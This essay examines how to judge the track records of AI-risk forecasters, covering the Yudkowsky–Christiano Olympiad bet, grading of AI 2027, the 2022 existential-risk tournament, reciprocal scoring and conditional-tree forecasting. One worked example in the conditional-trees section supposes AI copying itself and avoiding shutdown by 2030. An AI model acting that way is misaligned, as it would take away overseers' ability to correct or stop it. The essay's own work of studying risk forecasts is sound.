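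Yudkowsky has disowned his early work and tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the writing of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel replied that the nanotechnology prediction is still relevant because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current prediction about AI, in that he was very confident both times that a new technology would soon kill everyone. That is a fair point, but people learn, so a mistake from 1999 is weaker evidence about someone's judgment than a mistake from last year.

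Others replied that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that people who break new ground will always have mixed records. He also pointed out that such scoring favours people who say little, or who average their own view with everyone else's before speaking. Another commenter thought the visible quality of a person's reasoning should count at least as much as their predictions, since nobody can run simple experiments on superhuman AI.

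Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are separate skills. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, so the two agreed more about how far to trust his probabilities than their argument suggested. Yudkowsky's two old failed predictions are a reason to be wary of his near-certainty, but they are far too little evidence to say how much lower his estimate should be.

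### The Olympiad disagreement

One recent forecast by Yudkowsky is much easier to score, because he and a named opponent gave different probabilities. In November 2021 he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

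In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that their models had solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* said the company's model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Christiano accepted that the event had happened.

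Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. If we treat trust as the chance that each man's forecasts are the right ones to use, probability theory says to multiply the ratio of trust by the ratio of their forecasts:

$$\frac{\text{trust in Yudkowsky}}{\text{trust in Christiano}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\text{trust in Yudkowsky}}{\text{trust in Christiano}}\times\frac{0.16}{0.08}$$

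Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16% and Christiano put it at 8%, so the win should double a reader's trust in Yudkowsky relative to Christiano. A reader who trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, and a reader who trusted Christiano four times as much should now trust him only twice as much. If no AI had won gold, the multiplier would have been 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91, which would have slightly favored Christiano.

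Several things suggest a smaller shift. The two men had spent only a few hours on the question, and Christiano said it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He first wrote that a win should give Yudkowsky double his weight, but moved that claim to a footnote after a commenter called it far too strong. He said it would also be reasonable to update very little.

A prediction's score also depends on its exact terms. In comments reproduced on the market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano noted that Yudkowsky had referred to AI's ability by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano had meant a system built before that summer's contest. Christiano would have said 10% for a version that allowed attempts until the end of the year, which lowers the multiplier to 1.6.

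Luck played a part as well. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and the two models failed on the sixth, which was much harder than the other five. He was right to doubt that an AI would solve it, but Yudkowsky gave no probability for this, so their forecasts on it can't be compared.

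One simple way to discount the evidence is to raise the multiplier to a power below 1. A power of one quarter, which is a judgment call, turns a multiplier of 2 into about 1.2. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and another gives 20%. A reader who trusts them equally would average these to 55%. Doubling the first person's weight raises the average to 67%, while multiplying it by 1.2 raises the average to 58%.

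Forecasts of 16% and 8% are also too close together to show quickly which forecaster is better. If 16% were the right probability for every question of this kind, it would take about 67 independent questions, on average, to produce 10-to-1 evidence in favor of the person who said 16%. With forecasts of 70% and 30%, it would take about seven. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for sharper disagreements that would resolve soon, and couldn't find any.

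The ledger lists the gold medal as a "hit" for Yudkowsky, which gives him too much credit, because he put the chance at only 16%. His Brier score on the question is 0.71, against 0.85 for Christiano (lower is better), and answering 50% would have scored 0.25. But most forecasters did badly on this question. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave 2.3%, for a score of 0.95, so Yudkowsky's forecast was poor in absolute terms but better than that of people with excellent records.

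### Grading *AI 2027*

A detailed scenario offers far more to check than a remark in an interview. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and its staff graded the first year's predictions themselves. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that AI progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

That figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category to stop these from dominating. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The individual results also vary a lot. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario's graph of the length of coding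 tasks AI can complete contained an error, so the graders compared progress with both the original and the corrected line. Progress was on schedule by one line and at 66% of the expected pace by the other.

An outside critic at Second Thoughts pointed to the weakest result, on how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. The gain was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and the rest of the scenario depends on this speedup. The graders responded that they had overestimated the starting point in early 2025, so the low figure partly reflects that correction.

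By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. The staff removed older predictions from this estimate, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-Bench miss no longer counted. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current speed of progress, but a track record has to include them. The update did acknowledge other misses, such as a Chinese national push on AI that hadn't happened and a rise in public concern that one survey didn't show.

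The written parts leave more room for generous grading. The scenario described models being "frequently" updated with new data, and the staff judged that this matched reality. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the staff had never defined "frequently" and that he had taken it to mean daily or weekly.

It is also unclear how likely the writers thought the scenario was. Eli Lifland, one of them, said in AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that any specific detail was unlikely, and recalled giving one detail perhaps 10% or 20%. His median for a superhuman AI programmer was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. The writers can point to their later medians if progress is slow and to the scenario if it is fast. The fair approach is to score the medians, and each revision from the date it appeared. In early 2026, the lead author's median for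 fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a November update announced that the "intelligence explosion" would probably happen in 2027 "After All".

Even so, *AI 2027* has done well compared with other forecasts, and Todd counts it among the most accurate. It badly underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario's boldest claim, a jump from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027, can't be checked yet.

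### What a fair scoring rule would require

A fair grader would first choose the people, by a rule that ignores how their predictions turned out, and then collect every checkable prediction they made in a set period, with its exact words and date. Someone who doesn't know who made each prediction should turn it into a question that can be scored, because graders who like the speaker will read vague phrases differently from graders who dislike them.

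If a prediction doesn't include a probability, the grader can ask the speaker for one. If the speaker won't answer, the grader can score the prediction twice, once with a high probability and once with a low one, and trust only conclusions that hold in both cases. Scoring the prediction against several deadlines keeps a near miss from counting the same as an error of decades.

The grader also needs to compare each prediction with what others said about the same question at about the same time, or with a simple trend line. The grader should decide in advance what would change a verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of his predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves four undecided.

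Public figures could save graders most of this work by publishing numerical forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, published hers for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, after scoring her forecasts for 2025. She had been slightly too optimistic about benchmarks and, like the median participant in the AI Digest survey, had greatly underestimated revenue. For 2026 she gave a 0.5% chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI, and about an 80% chance that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. Given the open problems AI has solved since, she was almost certainly wrong about the paper, and because she gave a number, anyone can calculate that the squared error of that forecast is 0.64.

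## Does accuracy on short-run questions show who is right about catastrophe?

Nobody can yet score an estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. A policymaker who weights AI risk estimates by track record therefore has to rely on short-run forecasts, such as Cotra's for 2026, which anyone can score soon after the year ends. This assumes that people who are accurate about the next year or two are also more likely to be right about the rest of the century. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allowed a partial test of this assumption, because the same people answered both short-run and long-run questions.

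### What the two groups estimated

The organisers used the usual definition of an AI catastrophe, and counted AI as causing extinction if it reduced the world's population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median estimates:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
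| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the near future. The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' estimate, but their estimate for 2100 was eight times as high.

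The superforecasters still took the risk from AI seriously. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, though only half as likely to cause a catastrophe. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Individual estimates varied far more than the medians. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a 2026 forum post, calculated that the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from about 0.0001% to 37%.

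Neither group changed its views much in four months of argument. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants blamed the format. They had argued in writing with mostly anonymous teammates, and one said he had waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by then. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

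Karger and colleagues suggest the less flattering explanation that people look for evidence confirming what they already think, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't be tested soon. Participants who believed strongly in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how much AI risk other participants would report.

### Were the more accurate forecasters less worried?

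The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the central test. The institute scored participants' short-run accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and sorted them into four equal groups by accuracy. The groups' estimates of risk by 2100 did not vary consistently with accuracy. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

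We might expect the most accurate quarter of participants to be less worried than the rest if the superforecasters' low estimates came from better general judgment, and more worried if the experts' high estimates came from a better understanding of the future. Neither side can use this tournament to claim that the best forecasters agree with it.

The test could have missed a modest relationship, though. With 169 people, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about $1/\sqrt{166}$, or 0.08, so a measured value of zero is compatible with anything from about −0.15 to 0.15. Scores on 38 questions also depend partly on luck, which pulls the measured correlation towards zero:

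$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{share of the variation in scores that comes from skill}}$$

If skill accounts for half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.21 would appear as 0.15, and so would a true correlation of 0.34 if skill accounts for only a fifth. The result therefore makes a strong link between accuracy and worry unlikely, but a moderate link in either direction is still possible.

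The experts did better on AI and worse on climate technology, so a combined score also hides both differences. A score for the AI questions alone would probably have favoured people with somewhat higher risk estimates, but it would have been based on a few closely related questions.

Another likely reason for the null result is that worried and unworried people made similar short-run forecasts, and so got similar scores despite their different beliefs about 2100. A passage quoted in the comments on the tournament's announcement reports "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI.

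Short-run tournaments are also a poor test of very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives 3% to each of 100 independent events and another gives each 0.38%. The chance that none of the events happens is about 5% if the first forecaster is right and 68% if the second is. A hundred non-events would therefore favour the second by about 14 to 1. With 38 such questions the ratio would be less than 3 to 1, and only some of the tournament's resolved questions were of this kind.

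Many people may not have stable views about probabilities this small. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. The two versions also gave different examples of probabilities, so either difference could have caused the gap. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but added that researchers had done very little work on forecasting low probabilities.

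Even a strong correlation would have been useful only if short-run skill carries over to distant events. Some evidence comes from *Long range subjective probability* (2016), which covers political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where expertise gave no advantage.

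These results were sensitive to single events. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war by then. Specialists could also study decades of nuclear proliferation, but AI catastrophe has no comparable history.

People with good records also disagree with one another about AI risk. Hadshar cites Metaculus forecasts of 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.9% for extinction. The extinction forecast is five times the superforecasters'. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with strong results in recent contests, also gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster, though he acknowledged that he was picking from a very small sample. A policymaker who selects people by track record must therefore still choose between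 good forecasters who disagree.

### Why waiting doesn't settle the dispute

Suppose each group's estimate of extinction is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, so that the chance is the same every year. The probability of getting through one year is then $0.97^{1/78}$ for the experts and $0.9962^{1/78}$ for the superforecasters. Each safe year favours the lower estimate by the ratio

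$$\left(\frac{0.9962}{0.97}\right)^{1/78}\approx 1.0003$$

Someone who starts out trusting the two groups equally would need about 2,000 safe years to reach odds of 2 to 1:

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.00034}\approx 2{,}000$$

If humanity reaches 2100, that would favor the superforecasters by only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. Someone who began with 50% trust in them would then have 50.7%. The estimates of catastrophe are further apart, at 12% and 2.13%, but it would still take about 500 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of 2 to 1 in the superforecasters' favor.

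Waiting tests extreme estimates much better than moderate ones. If someone gives a 99% chance of extinction by 2100 and it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the superforecasters over that person by about 100 to 1. But most of the disagreement between organised panels is among estimates below 20%, which are all compatible with nothing happening.

The calculation assumes constant risk, which neither group believed. On their own estimates, the absence of extinction by the end of 2030 would favour the superforecasters by only 1.0002 to 1, compared with 1.003 to 1 if the risk were spread evenly. The total by 2100 would still be 1.03 to 1, because it depends only on the two groups' estimates for that date, so most of the evidence would come after 2030.

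Each safe year would be stronger evidence about who is right if AI became powerful enough to make the annual danger large. Suppose one person thinks such AI would carry a 10% chance of extinction each year and another thinks 1%. Each safe year with such AI then favours the second person by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1, and the evidence reaches 2 to 1 in their favour after a little over seven years. This would be fast enough to be useful, but humanity would have to live through the danger to get the evidence, and a regulator has to decide before then.

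Questions about AI capability can provide stronger evidence sooner. One tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do everything humans can) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%. If he does, the evidence favours the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it favours the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1. Either result would help show who understood the pace of AI, but not who was right about its dangers. After the 2030 questions resolve, the institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on long-run risk.

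### The June 2026 estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked for an overall estimate and for estimates that assume slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates of an AI catastrophe were:

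| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The estimate changes by a factor of five for 2100 and about twelve for 2030, depending on the scenario. These differences are roughly as large as the gap between the experts and superforecasters in 2022, so a minister who uses the panel's 5% should also ask what assumptions about AI it rests on. Todd reports that AI has solved hundreds of open mathematics problems, which fits the slow scenario poorly, but the rapid scenario also requires robots that match the best human workers.

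To combine the two conditional estimates, we need to know how likely each scenario is, and that has been difficult to ask about. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that an earlier scenario question was really about what panellists would later say about AI progress, and the institute revised its report.

Panellists on both sides agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

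Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about those smaller disasters. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. So it would be wrong to describe superforecasters as generally complacent about AI.

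This smaller event is also unlikely to show which group has better judgment. Both groups thought that if it happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. This implies a probability by 2035 of about 31% for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters, which are too close for one outcome to show which group was more accurate.

### Different experts give different expert estimates

Between the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel, the median expert estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% to 5%, even though AI had advanced faster than most experts expected. Both used the same definition of catastrophe. Some experts may have changed their minds, but the most likely reason for most of the fall is that the institute asked different people.

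The 2022 experts were volunteers, and the organisers found it hard to recruit people willing to spend months on the project. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the most serious threats to humanity. Half of the experts then dropped out, so those who finished may have been unusually committed to the subject. By contrast, the institute chose the 2026 panel's experts largely for their prominence.

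*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers a third group, 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential security. Their median estimate was higher still, at 25%, but it isn't directly comparable with the other two because it was for extinction or permanent human disempowerment. One commenter noted that researchers who study AI's present-day harms would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

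An official could therefore report an "expert" estimate of 5%, 12% or 25%, and much of the difference would come from whom the organisers invited. The more worried groups aren't necessarily biased. People may work on AI safety because they studied the arguments and found them convincing, in which case leaving them out would remove the best-informed opinions. But people in the tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. This suggests that some of the variation comes from a general tendency to expect disaster, which has little to do with knowledge of AI.

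### How far should errors about capability carry over?

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress after 2022 by more than the experts did. They may also have underestimated the danger, depending on why their risk estimates were low. A risk estimate combines the chance that very capable AI arrives with the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe, and the benchmark results are direct evidence only about the first.

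Tournament participants gave two kinds of reasons for their low estimates of the risk. Some doubted that making AI models larger would keep improving them, or pointed out that earlier predictions of advanced AI had failed. These arguments look much weaker now. Others argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely difficult, that remote communities would survive, and that people would defend themselves. An AI's score on a mathematics test is little evidence for or against these other arguments.

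A follow-up survey shows how much each part mattered. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or something that transforms the world as much.

| Median estimate of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
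| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

These figures differ slightly from the main results because fewer people answered, and the second question asked about human extinction without specifying the cause. The median superforecaster gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's experts now expect it by about 2050 if it arrives this century. Someone who accepts that date should raise the superforecasters' estimate about fourfold, to 1%. The experts' estimate also rises, so it is still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from nine times. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after AGI arrives.

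There are good reasons to think the superforecasters' error goes further than this. Their 1% allowed for AGI as late as 2070, and AGI in the 2030s would leave less time to prepare. They may also have underestimated AI because they expected an unusual trend to end, and the same habit would make them underestimate an unprecedented disaster.

Skill at forecasting AI benchmarks does little to help predict how governments and the public would respond to a dangerous AI. The experts also tend to expect dramatic change, which misled them about hydrogen and carbon capture and could inflate their estimates of catastrophe.

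Errors in forecasting AI capabilities should therefore carry over fully to the part of a risk estimate that depends on when powerful AI arrives, but only weakly to the rest. Changing the assumed arrival date also moves the estimate more than changing whom we trust. In the follow-up survey, the average of the two groups' medians is 1.1% with no assumption about AGI. Giving the experts three times as much weight, because they did better on benchmarks, raises it to 1.6%. Keeping equal weights but assuming AGI by 2070 raises it to 3.5%.

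## Can judgments about events decades away be scored before they resolve?

Experts and superforecasters disagree mostly about what will happen after AGI arrives, and it may be decades before anyone can check. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have therefore looked for things they can measure now, such as how well people predict one another's estimates and which events in the next few years would change their minds.

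### How reciprocal scoring works

Intersubjective accuracy is how well a person predicts what other forecasters will say. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using it alongside ordinary accuracy for subjects that are hard to score objectively, such as long-range scenarios. They favour reciprocal scoring, in which the organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median.

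Suppose two teams estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and each person is scored against the other team's median. The five members of one team say 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 10%, and the other team's median is 5%. The person who said 4% has a squared error of 0.0001, and the person who said 10% has a squared error of 0.0025, which is 25 times as large. The organiser can pay the prizes once both teams have answered, instead of in 2100.

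People may not answer honestly under this rule. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers wins if all three choose it, so they don't need to do the modelling to win.

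Only 500 million can win, instead of one of the lazy answers, if Anna always does the serious modelling, Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* makes the same point about teams: if each expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on.

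Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model, in which a forecaster cares both about the truth, with weight $\alpha$, and about the prize, with weight $\pi$. If $t$ is her own best estimate and $m$ is what she expects the others to say, her best report is

$$f=\frac{\alpha t+\pi m}{\alpha+\pi}$$

If she thinks the others are unbiased, she expects their answers to match hers on average, so $m$ equals $t$ and she reports her true belief. But suppose she believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best report is then 3.6%. The method therefore gets honest answers only from people who expect the other team to roughly agree with them, and on AI risk many people know that the other team doesn't.

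### Two tests of the method

Karger and colleagues ran an experiment in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. Everyone forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another for the same prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that the winners would be chosen at random. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

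| Group | Error of best estimates | Error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters gave best estimates as accurate as those of people who tried to predict the events themselves. The first group did slightly worse when the researchers scored the full range of values each person gave. Both groups clearly beat the control group.

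So rewarding people for predicting skilled forecasters' judgments works nearly as well as rewarding them for predicting events, at least when the forecasters are skilled at the questions asked. The superforecasters in this experiment were, with the lowest median error on both measures. The experiment can't show what happens when the panel itself may be wrong, which is the worry about estimates for 2100.

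A second study shows how that can happen. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans COVID-19 would kill, and how 13 policies or packages of policies would change the toll. The teams couldn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can observe what a policy would have done if the country had adopted it, so the ranking can't be tested directly. Later research supported parts of it, such as the low value of banning only large gatherings, but found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

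The death toll forecasts could be checked against actual deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. Forecasters had given a one in four chance that deaths would exceed roughly that level. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 had occurred by late September. Agreement between independent teams shows that the method gives stable answers, but skilled people who read the same evidence can make the same mistake.

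The forecasters also mostly reported what they believed. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always given their exact beliefs, and the other seven had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

### Does predicting the consensus show good judgment?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If this skill, called intersubjective accuracy, is a good substitute for a track record, the finding is evidence that the risk is low.

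A less interesting explanation is that people often assume others think as they do, which helps anyone whose views are typical of the group. Suppose the group's median is 1%. A participant who believes 1% and assumes that everyone agrees will predict the median perfectly without any special skill. One who believes 15% and expects the others to say 8% will do badly. Neither score is evidence about AI. More than half of the tournament's participants were superforecasters, whose estimates were mostly low, so people with low estimates were probably closer to the typical view. By contrast, accuracy on resolved questions had no clear link with risk estimates.

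Karger and colleagues respond to the objection that their method rewards knowledge of the consensus. They argue that the organiser should choose a panel with proven accuracy, because the best way to predict accurate people's answers is to work out the right answer. This argument is convincing for next month's oil price but much weaker for AI catastrophe, because no panel has a record on similar events.

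They also considered that people with private information might leave it out because the other team wouldn't know it. Their remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who knows the fact should use it. But if an AI company employee has seen an unreleased model, each outsider's chance of learning the same thing may be more like 0.1%. The other team would then miss it about 95% of the time, and the employee would do best to answer as if the model didn't exist.

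An organiser could instead ask people to predict each side's estimates. Karger and colleagues describe a similar proposal for debates about China, in which forecasters predict what each of four schools of thought would say. On AI, this would identify people who understand both the worried and the sceptical position. They are worth listening to, although being able to predict both sides' estimates doesn't show which side is right.

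### When a predicted vote share looks like a probability

Answers to questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. In the first survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then estimated what percentage of panellists would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In November 2025 the institute presented these figures as probabilities, as if experts had given rapid progress a 23% chance.

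Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario will answer 30%, and so will one who is 99% sure.

The two numbers match in one special case. If everyone will agree in 2030 about which scenario came true, a person who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should expect an average vote share of 10%. Real panellists will probably disagree. Suppose this person expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid, and 15% to choose it even if progress hasn't been. The expected vote share is

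$$0.1\times 80\% + 0.9\times 15\% = 21.5\%$$

A person who thinks rapid progress is unlikely can therefore honestly give an answer close to the average expert's 23%. Nobody can convert the vote share into a probability without knowing how much the panel will disagree.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the panel's report, defended the question in the comments on Bouchard's post. Overall AI progress has no agreed measurement, and asking about the panel's later verdict lets the institute pay people for accurate answers. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

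Bouchard also criticised the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. People who expected less progress had no lower option, so the question may have nudged them towards higher expectations. Murphy replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some critics thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

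### Conditional trees

Other researchers have asked about real events, but chosen ones that should come early and bear on the distant outcome. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) began *Conditional Trees* by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three skilled generalist forecasters. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would greatly change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some events mattered only if an earlier one had occurred, which gives the tree its branches. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, the earliest of which resolve by 2030.

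Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then judged how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these judgments to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer.

Let $u$ be a person's current estimate of the risk and $c$ the chance that the event happens. The estimate will become $u_1$ if it happens and $u_0$ if it doesn't. The size of a change from $b$ to $a$ is

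$$D(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

and the value of information is the average size of the two possible changes:

$$\text{value of information}=c\,D(u_1,u)+(1-c)\,D(u_0,u)$$

The most informative question possible is whether AI will cause extinction, since its answer would remove all uncertainty about the outcome. The researchers express the value of every other question as a percentage of this question's value, $-u\ln u-(1-u)\ln(1-u)$, where $u$ is the forecast probability of extinction.

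In an example from Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will be copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The question of whether it happens has a value of about 0.0104 out of a maximum of 0.50, so the answer would give her about 2% of the information she would get from knowing whether the catastrophe occurs.

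A more dramatic event can be worth less if it is unlikely. If Alice would triple her estimate to 60% after some disaster, but gives the disaster only a 1% chance, its value is about 0.8% of the maximum. The disaster probably won't happen by 2030, and she would learn almost nothing from its absence.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. Among questions resolving later, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

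The most informative question, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The best platform question, about success in controlling AI smarter than people, scored 0.28%. About 20% of the topics in the interview questions concerned harms from AI, compared with 7% on the platforms, which focused on how fast AI would advance.

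These results depend on eight people making quick judgments about very small probabilities. The questions from public platforms were also easy to beat, because people had chosen them out of interest rather than for their bearing on extinction. It's still useful to know that the answers to many of the most popular questions about AI would do little to change how worried a sceptic is.

A deeper weakness of conditional trees is that they record only how forecasters say they would change their minds. The political experts Tetlock studied changed their minds much less than their own earlier statements required. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether the forecasters have updated as they said they would. Until then, a conditional tree can help a government decide what to watch, but it can't show whose estimate for 2100 is better.

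### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The adversarial collaboration described by Rosenberg and colleagues went further by asking opponents to find the most informative events together. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, above 10%.

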